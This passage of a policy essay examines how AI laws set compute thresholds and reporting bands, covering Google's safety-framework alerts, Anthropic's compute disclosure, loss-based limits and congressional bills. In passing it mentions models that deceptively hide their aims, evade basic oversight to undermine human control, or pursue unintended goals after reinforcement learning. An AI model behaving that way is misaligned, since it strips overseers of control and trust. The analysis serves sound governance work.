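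The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, dates from April 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* that it was the fourth edition in 23 months and still the newest in late September. Google raised the recommended security for several critical capability levels and added a lower class of threshold, the tracked capability level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, treats these as the two main changes.

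Tracked levels apply where a model could cause "significant but not severe" harm, and Google scales its precautions to match. The two levels so far cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. A model at a tracked level needs a risk assessment but not a safety case, a structured argument, required at critical levels, that Google has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In February 2025, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still had a critical level for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims.

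A tracked level resembles the EU's lower tier more than the floor of a reporting band. It exists because of a smaller harm that matters in itself, whereas an alert threshold exists only to warn of the level above it. A model could stay at a tracked level for years without approaching the critical level. Google does not say how many deaths or how much damage would separate significant harm from severe harm, so an outsider would struggle to tell where the tracked range begins or ends.

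Google's models set off alerts several times in 2025 and early 2026. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the first, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company then planned to test cyber abilities more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

A few weeks later, on 1 August, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that a version of the model built for longer reasoning had also reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This case was harder because Google could not yet say whether the model had reached the critical level. Google released it anyway, with extra safeguards and an internal safety case, and continued its analysis. In November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that the model had not reached the critical level.

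| Model | Google's report | Alert thresholds reached | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | Cyber | Planned more frequent tests and faster safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Added safeguards, wrote an internal safety case, studied the model further |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Cyber | Kept safeguards in place |
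| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Cyber | Ran additional tests, kept safeguards in place |

Google concluded that none of the four had reached a critical level. By February 2026 its leading models had been in the alert range for cyberattacks for more than half a year, and their abilities had grown considerably in that time. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hardest problems in one set of cybersecurity tests in August 2025. In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12, apparently on the same problems, but it solved none of 13 newer ones from start to finish. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a further increase in cyber abilities, still short of the critical level. A regulator told only that an alert had occurred would have missed this growth, so a useful report from inside a band should also include the scores.

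Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, did not set off the alert for weapons, although it did better than Deep Think on some biology tests. Google had changed its method between the two models, giving more weight to the harm a model would probably cause in the real world and less to its abilities alone. This may well be an improvement, and Google kept its safeguards in place. But the company both judged its models' performance and set the alert threshold. If a reporting band were set in law, the developer would at least not choose its lower limit.

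Other companies have responded to doubt by taking full precautions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July. Similarly, if Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies the safeguards for that level. When a developer can afford the safeguards, this approach handles measurement error without a lighter tier. It is less suitable for a law, because a small developer would face the full duties just because it could not rule out a risk.

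It is unclear whether Google told any government about the alerts before it told the public. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not mention any such notice. Under the current framework, Google aims to share information with governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Neither an alert nor a critical level that Google believes it has under control meets that test. Google has signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk that they release, so European officials should have received some of these results. No American state had a comparable right to them in 2025.

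Google published the alerts itself, but a duty to report them would have given a regulator more detail. To prevent misuse, Google withheld the scenarios it had used to assess Deep Think's weapons risk. That is a sensible reason not to publish them, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a regulator. A confidential report could also have arrived before the release, while it was still uncertain whether the model had reached the critical level.

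In September 2026 Google went further and withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against critical and tracked levels for weapons and for loss of human control, so Google is already using the new lower tier.

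A regulator could not rely on companies to do all this voluntarily. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Many companies promised only to act "as appropriate" or said that they "may consider" a step, and some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. Stelling and colleagues see the present policies as better suited to internal use than to holding companies to account. They also want thresholds to include safety margins, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

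California's law gives these policies some force, since the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a developer promised only to consider responding to an alert, it would be hard to show that it had broken that promise.

### What Developers A and B would file

The following design is a hypothetical example for an American state with its line at 10^26 FLOP. No legislature has proposed it. Like the line, the reporting band is defined by compute, and it starts at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the hypothetical floor used earlier. Each filing would go to the state office that already receives reports of safety incidents.

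| Event | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Sends a notice two weeks before starting a run of 9 × 10^25 | Files nothing for a run of 2.5 × 10^25 |
| After training | Sends a final compute count and a summary of its safety tests within 30 days, or before release if that is sooner | Files nothing |
| Change of plan | Sends a new notice within two weeks of deciding to add 1.5 × 10^25, which will take it over the line | Sends its first notice within two weeks of learning that longer fine-tuning will bring its total to 3.1 × 10^25 |

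The notice would fit on a page. A would state the planned compute and how it calculated that figure, the expected dates of the run, whether it intended to release the model openly, and a contact for the office. A would not need the office's approval and could start training without waiting for a reply.

The summary after training would list the dangerous abilities A had tested for, the results, and how much effort A had put into getting the model to show what it could do. Without that last item, a developer could test weakly and report a reassuring score. The law would not require any particular test, so a developer that had run none would report that. This would keep costs down but allow some nearly empty reports, from which the office could still learn which developers were building large models without testing them.

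Both documents would be confidential, like the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send to California. The office would publish only the yearly number of notices and a general account of the test results, without naming any company. When the state reviewed its compute threshold, officials could compare the results for models just below 10^26 with those for models above it.

Once A decided on the extra reinforcement learning, it would count as a frontier developer in California or New York and take on the duties above the line. A could reuse its earlier tests in the full assessment, except where the additional training might have changed the results. B's only duty, at 3.1 × 10^25, would be to file a summary when it finished training.

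The design gives the state early warning and some evidence about where the line should be, but apart from the credit for earlier tests, it does little to reduce the burden of crossing the line. To address the worry that light duties will grow into heavy ones, the statute would list everything the notice and the summary must contain. The office could not add to the list by regulation, so the legislature would have to pass another law to require more from developers in the band.

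## The case for making large developers report whatever their distance from a line

Hard lines and reporting bands both rest on the assumption that a model's distance from a fixed figure shows whether a regulator needs to hear about it. Several writers and at least one leading developer now doubt this. They would have large developers report because of their size, their spending or how quickly their systems are improving. In the purest version of this view, Developer A would report on both its run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a run a tenth that size.

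### Spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They suggest applying frontier AI law to a company once its yearly spending on AI research or on compute passes a set amount. American law often regulates companies rather than products in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that make them.

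Their case against compute lines starts with OpenAI's release of o1 after the veto of California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill's supporters had chosen 10^26 FLOP as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, while many people had expected its next frontier model to be much larger than GPT-4. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the line. These models also do better when they have more time to think, which uses compute that training totals don't include.

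Counting the compute is also getting harder. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and legislators have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. Some future models may keep learning after release. A developer might also use a model above the line to find a better design, then train a new model on that design with too little compute to cross the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions can be answered, but they worry that each has several possible answers, that different states will choose different ones, and that developers will have a reason to prefer whichever keeps a model just under the line. The same questions would arise at the floor of a band.

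A trigger based on the developer also lets reports cover risks that do not belong to any one model, such as the theft of a company's algorithmic secrets or an employee's sabotage of its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that regulation's chief task, at least for now, is to help the government and the public find out how large the risks are. Supporters of a band want much the same thing, but under a band any developer that trains one of the few models covered would report on that model. Under a spending trigger, a few developers would report on everything they do.

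A company could also stay just below a spending threshold. If the threshold were a billion dollars a year, a company that spent 950 million would not have to report, and it might be tempted to move some research into a separate firm to stay below it. But this would probably be harder on a developer than staying below a compute threshold. A developer can trim one training run by a few per cent and lose little, whereas holding down its whole research budget would slow all its work, year after year.

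Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, and they would keep a smaller role for rules about particular models. A legislature could therefore adopt their trigger for large companies and add a reporting band for other developers.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic provided strong new evidence that a compute line can miss leading models. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the statement. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. Laboratories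 usually keep such figures secret, and he acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors.

The figures do not seem to depend on a narrow way of counting. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic had confirmed the figures include reinforcement learning and other work after the main run, which the state laws also count. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and that the models below that figure were probably some of the mid-sized Opus versions. He is guessing, since Anthropic gave no totals for individual models.

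If Nesov is right, Anthropic's biggest models make it a large frontier developer in California, so it must follow a safety framework. But the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply only to models above 10^26, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for most of the models it released this year. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

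Suppose a second company matched Anthropic's efficiency but never used more than 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model. It would not be a frontier developer, however high its revenue, and none of the three state laws would require it to have a framework, report incidents or undergo audits.

The disclosure also casts doubt on forecasts of how many models these laws will cover. Crowell & Moring's figure of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 probably relies on outside estimates of compute, and Anthropic has said that such estimates were too high in its case. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, so it has less than a month to take this into account.

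A reporting band that reached down to 3 × 10^25 might have caught some of these Claude models. It would have included a model at 8 × 10^25 but not one at 2 × 10^25, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how many there were of each, since "considerably less" than 10^26 could describe either. Still, a band exists to collect the kind of fact that Anthropic disclosed. If developers had been required to report a compute count after each run, a state office could have learned months earlier that strong models were appearing below its threshold. Instead, it had to wait for a company to decide that the matter was important enough to give up a trade secret.

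### A lower compute line for large developers

Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold rather than adding a reporting band. When it supported SB 53, it described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point. In June 2026 it published two policy frameworks, in which one of its main requests was for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). According to McCandlish, the company has also recommended since June that the threshold for large developers' models fall to 10^25.

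The figure then appeared in a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. The draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The article also quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complaining that the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies.

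Safety advocates criticised the draft as too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. A bill can therefore set a lower line but give the government only weak powers above it, so the line and the powers need to be judged separately.

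McCandlish thinks the lower line would affect Anthropic more than most developers. He cannot see other companies' figures, but he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, so more of its models would fall between 10^25 and 10^26. It counts in the proposal's favour that the company expects to bear more of the burden than its rivals.

Anthropic's proposal and Ball and Ramakrishnan's both single out large developers, but Anthropic's still depends on the size of the model. A large developer would have no duties for a model at 9 × 10^24, and the jump in duties at 10^25 would be as steep as the present one at 10^26. Anthropic's proposal would also require a large developer with a model at 3 × 10^25 to meet every duty that applies above the line, whereas a band would require only a notice and a summary of tests.

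Better algorithms will also make the new threshold less useful, as they have the old one. McCandlish seems to accept this, since he argues that regulators should look beyond the size of single training runs to what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Two weeks earlier OpenAI had proposed a different measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss.

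In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text, from the tokens before it. To measure the loss, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

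Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects some of the main methods of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

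A clear advantage of measuring loss rather than compute is that loss falls when better algorithms let a developer pretrain a stronger model with the same amount of compute. A limit on loss would therefore capture some of the progress that a compute line at 10^26 misses. Loss can also change quickly. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own systems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

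OpenAI would have needed about eleven months to cross Pachocki's 0.02-wide window at its earlier pace, and about seven weeks at its recent pace. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted testing on a small amount of text.

A single limit is hard to apply to several companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first reports a loss per token of 0.70 and the second 0.54, and only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number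 of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

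One problem with a limit on loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's internal scale, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

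Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's chart, which shows nearly the same loss for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted that comparison. But if it is even roughly right, a limit on loss would have captured very little of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how developers would respond. A developer could avoid the limit, giving up almost nothing, by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrain and which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent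 incidents, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

The first objection is persuasive against using loss alone, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The other two objections apply mainly to limits. A developer has little reason to deliberately worsen its loss figures, or to rearrange its training, if it only has to report the figures and nothing happens when they fall. Loss may therefore work better in a regular report than as a limit. A band beneath a loss limit would have both problems, because developers would still want to avoid reaching the limit.

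### Regular reports on several measures

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. No single total would then decide whether a developer had to report, and a gain that didn't appear in one measure might appear in another. For instance, the jump from GPT-4o to o3 would have appeared in the test of finished models.

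Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a first attempt at such reporting. It gives current figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee and stop its AI agents, and how it divides its compute between uses. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators, with access similar to that of its own risk staff, to check the figures and report incidents.

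All three measures describe the company rather than a model, so they have no natural equivalent in a band set by training compute. A developer might hand most of its research over to AI without training a model with anything near 10^26 operations. California's officials would not learn this from a count of each model's operations, but they might from a quarterly report on how much of the research was done by people and how much by AI.

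However, such reports give officials no rule for when to act. If AI's share of research rose from 40% to 60% in a quarter, someone would still have to decide whether that called for an inspection, and a developer could not know in advance what would prompt one. If the regulator set a figure for this, it would create a new line and again have to decide what to require just below it. Anthropic also chose these measures itself and reports them voluntarily. Companies would have to agree on what counts as research performed by AI before a regulator could compare them.

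### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
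|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Trahan | Senator Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | Government may block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval | Model must meet federal safety standards; the Commerce Secretary may block it |
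| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | Regulator may set them |

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest link to developer size. Representatives Obernolte and Franklin introduced the original version in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its duties varied with the size of the frontier developer and included model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. These duties depend on a company's size, like the lighter duties for smaller firms in the state laws, so they do not form a band. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

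The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would therefore learn a lot about models planned for release, but would have less reason to hear about models that developers use only internally.

The SAFE AI Act would go further. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer deployed it inside or outside the company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew or what inputs its research used, and require a set level of human oversight. To enforce a limit on growth, officials would need to see a developer's results repeatedly, which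 is much closer to regular reporting than to a notice triggered by one large run. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills by what developers would have to do, not by how large a model or company must be before the duties apply. None of the provisions they describe is a reporting band. They note that none of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could probably still create a band. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

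### The small developer close to a dangerous capability

Supporters of a band reasonably reply that if only large companies report, a small developer could come close to a dangerous capability without any regulator hearing of it. The hypothetical example below adds Developer C, a start-up that plans a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP but whose revenue and spending are both too low for a trigger based on size. Developer A is large and also has a second, smaller model.

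| Training run | Band from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Line at 10^25 for large developers | Spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, 9 × 10^25 | Notice and test summary | Full duties | Reports |
| Developer A, 8 × 10^24 | Nothing | Nothing | Reports |
| Developer C, 6 × 10^25 | Notice and test summary | Nothing | Nothing |

The choice of size measure affects how many companies are in C's position. A well-funded start-up can spend a billion dollars on research before it sells anything. A spending test would cover it, but a revenue test like the one in the state laws would not. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would therefore leave a smaller gap than Anthropic's would if Anthropic defined large developers by revenue.

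Anthropic's disclosure makes the remaining gap more worrying, because the less compute a strong model needs, the more companies can afford to train one. backslashN therefore fears that plans for international agreements, which rely on monitoring large computing clusters, are in trouble. Nesov is less alarmed, guessing that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that a developer using this year's better methods would still need about 10^26 to match it. If serious dangers begin at that level, a start-up that reached it would already be at the American line, and a reporting band below the line would give the state some warning as the start-up approached.

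But the reply works only as long as dangerous models need more compute than the band's floor. The efficiency gains that weaken a line at 10^26 FLOP also weaken a floor at 3 × 10^25. If a start-up could build a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would not have to report under either the band or a rule for large developers.

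## How wide a band must be, given measurement error and algorithmic progress

The hypothetical band used so far starts at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under a third of the American threshold. It starts that low because developers miscount their compute and because better algorithms let them build an equally capable model with less of it. The allowance for better algorithms is much larger than the one for miscounting, and it grows every month that the threshold stays the same.

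### Guard bands in engineering

An inspector who checks a product against a limit has only a measurement, which may differ from the true value. If the inspector accepts every item that measures within the limit, an item that measures almost exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of actually being outside it, according to JCGM (2012), a measurement guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology.

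The usual remedy is a guard band, a strip between the limit and the reading at which the inspector acts. Its width depends on the standard deviation of the readings, s, which measures how far they typically fall from the true value. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the guard band is 2s wide, the inspector will accept an item that is over the limit at most 2.3% of the time. A guard band of 1.64s raises that to 5%. So if developers must report any reading above a point 1.64s below the regulatory threshold, a model that is truly at the threshold will go unreported 5% of the time.

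Police officers with radar guns put the guard band above the limit. In JCGM's example, the radar's readings have a standard deviation of 2%, so an officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h needs a reading of about 107. An AI regulator could reasonably use a band on each side of its threshold. It could ask for a notice at readings well below 10^26, where a mistake means a page of paperwork for the developer, and fine a developer for lacking a safety framework only when the count was clearly above 10^26.

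JCGM treats the acceptable rate of error as a business or policy decision, so it need not be 5%. Two of its other points matter more for AI. First, measurement errors cause few wrong decisions when few items are close to the limit, so a guard band is less useful if most models are far from the threshold. Second, the method assumes that the property being measured is a single number with essentially one true value. Training compute fits that description fairly well, but it is much less clear that dangerous capabilities do.

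### Errors in counting compute

A developer can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips it uses, the seconds they run, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Suppose Developer A runs 25,000 chips for 84 days, each capable of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips average 50% of their top speed, the total is about 9 × 10^25 operations. If they average 56%, it is just over 10^26, so an error of six percentage points in this one input can put A's estimate on the wrong side of the American threshold.

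The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept this method. For many language models, they also accept a rule of thumb that estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. With either method, the provider must believe that its estimate is accurate to within 30%. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers have to make some estimates before training ends. A provider could therefore report 7.7 × 10^24 operations for a model that actually used 10^25, the European threshold, and still follow the guidelines.

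The guidelines do not give a probability for the 30%. If it represents two standard deviations, s is 15%, and 1.64s is about 25%. A band that allows only for counting errors would then start at about 0.75 of the line, or 7.5 × 10^25 in the American states. (The Commission measures the 30% against the reported figure, not the true one, which would give 0.80 here.) Applying a European tolerance to an American line is an assumption, so these figures are only a rough guide. With errors of this size, Developer A's estimate of 9 × 10^25 would leave a roughly 23% chance that the true total was above 10^26.

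A stricter rule that cut the share of missed models from 5% to 2.3% would lower the floor only from 0.75 to 0.70.

A guard band works for errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, but not for disagreements about what to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But it may leave out failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A state with different counting rules would get a different total for the same model.

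Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that rules in the EU and the United States relied on developers' own compute counts, which regulators had no independent technical way to verify. He describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This is close to a reporting band, except that the cloud company rather than the developer would notice that a threshold was near. A regulator that received these warnings would have a second count to compare with the developer's. However, cloud billing records don't cover developers that own their data centres, and a customer could divide its work among several cloud companies.

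### Algorithmic progress

If the purpose of a line is to catch models with a certain level of ability, better algorithms gradually move that ability below it. The size of this drift depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability is falling. The best-known recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's score C to its training compute F with a simple equation:

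C = k log F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

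At that sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.45 (the square root of six) in six months. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP when a law comes into force takes about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP six months later. Multiplying by 0.75 to allow for counting errors gives about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 0.31 of the threshold, which rounds to the hypothetical floor of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

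Counting errors alone would justify only a narrow band. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, its effect exceeds theirs after about eight weeks. Counting compute perfectly would raise the six-month floor only from 0.31 to 0.41 of the threshold. More precise counting rules would help a developer tell whether it had crossed the threshold, but they would not allow a much narrower band.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, depending on which family of Llama models is used to estimate k. Their central figure rises to ninefold if they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. They also had too little data to test whether efficiency improves faster for large models than for small ones, which matters for a threshold as high as 10^26. Older estimates are lower. *Mechanisms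 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about threefold a year, and the estimate of a doubling every nine months, mentioned earlier, is equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year.

The table applies four of these rates to a threshold of 10^26, with the same allowance for counting errors. Each column assumes a different wait before anyone can change the threshold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Floor if the line moves after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
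|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.8 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 4.4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 9-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^23 |

The necessary width depends as much on how long a state takes to change its threshold as on the rate of algorithmic progress. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions once a year and can only recommend that the legislature change them. If progress is sixfold a year, a band would need a floor of 1.3 × 10^25 to last one year, which would cover Developer B, and a floor below the European threshold to last two. A floor of 3 × 10^25 is therefore right for a state that can change its threshold every six months, or for one that reviews it yearly if the slowest estimate of progress is correct.

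A fixed band soon stops covering models at the capability level the legislature had in mind. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, then after about eight months, matching a model that was at the threshold when the law took effect will take less than 3 × 10^25 operations. A developer could then build such a model without notifying the state. The band would still cover more capable models trained with more compute.

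The legislature could avoid this by putting a schedule in the statute. The floor might start at 7.5 × 10^25 and fall to 3.1 × 10^25 after six months and 1.3 × 10^25 after a year, with the schedule restarting whenever the legislature resets the threshold. Developers could look up the floor for any future date, which makes a schedule more predictable than a floor tied to the largest model so far. But the schedule would depend on a guess about the rate of progress, and each reduction would bring in developers that had never dealt with the regulator.

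In the Institute for Law & AI's comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that without regular updates a law may soon stop covering the models it was written for. They suggest reviews at predictable intervals and a clause limiting which models an update can cover, for example only those that are the most advanced in at least one field. Such a clause would suit a reporting floor that falls on a schedule, because it would keep the floor from eventually covering university projects.

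They also point out that a line can become too low. The calculation above assumes that an ability that was dangerous when the law passed will still be dangerous a year later. This may be true of help with a biological weapon. It is less likely to be true of help with some cyberattacks, because defenders can use better models too and may have fixed the weaknesses the attacks relied on. If legislators instead want the line to cover only the leading models of the day, it should rise as developers use more compute, and there is no reason to lower the floor.

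### What training compute leaves out

A band sized for steady progress can still be too narrow if progress comes in jumps. One such jump came when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group, found that these reasoning models brought a one-off improvement and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. Every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

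On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1.77 and its reasoning model o3 scored 2.51. By a rough calculation with k at 0.168, a developer would have needed about 80 times as much training compute to get the same improvement from compute alone. With the values of k for the separate Llama families, the multiple ranges from about 40 to nearly 500. Even the lowest figure is far outside a band that covers a factor of three.

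The state laws count reinforcement learning, but an operation spent on it can add much more ability than one spent on pretraining, so total compute is a poor guide to a model's ability. This may become less of a problem. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an online forum, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute and they could no longer expand it so cheaply. The evidence from Anthropic, discussed below, does not yet show this slowdown.

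Distillation is harder to fit into a band. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model gains much of the larger one's ability. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model could therefore have much of the ability of a model well above the line and a legal total far below the floor. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for a similar reason, so the sixfold rate does not account for them. If one company trains both models, the regulator will at least know about the larger one. To cover the other cases, a legislator would do better to require a notice for any model distilled from one above the line than to keep lowering the floor.

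Training totals also omit inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions, so a developer can improve a model's results after filing its report by letting the model work for longer. Arnold and Bernardo still defend training compute as a measure because, with equal inference compute, the model with more training compute tends to do better. That supports using training compute to compare models, but the measure is less useful for judging how close a model is to being dangerous, because that depends on how much inference compute the user is willing to pay for.

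### Whether a model can be just below a capability

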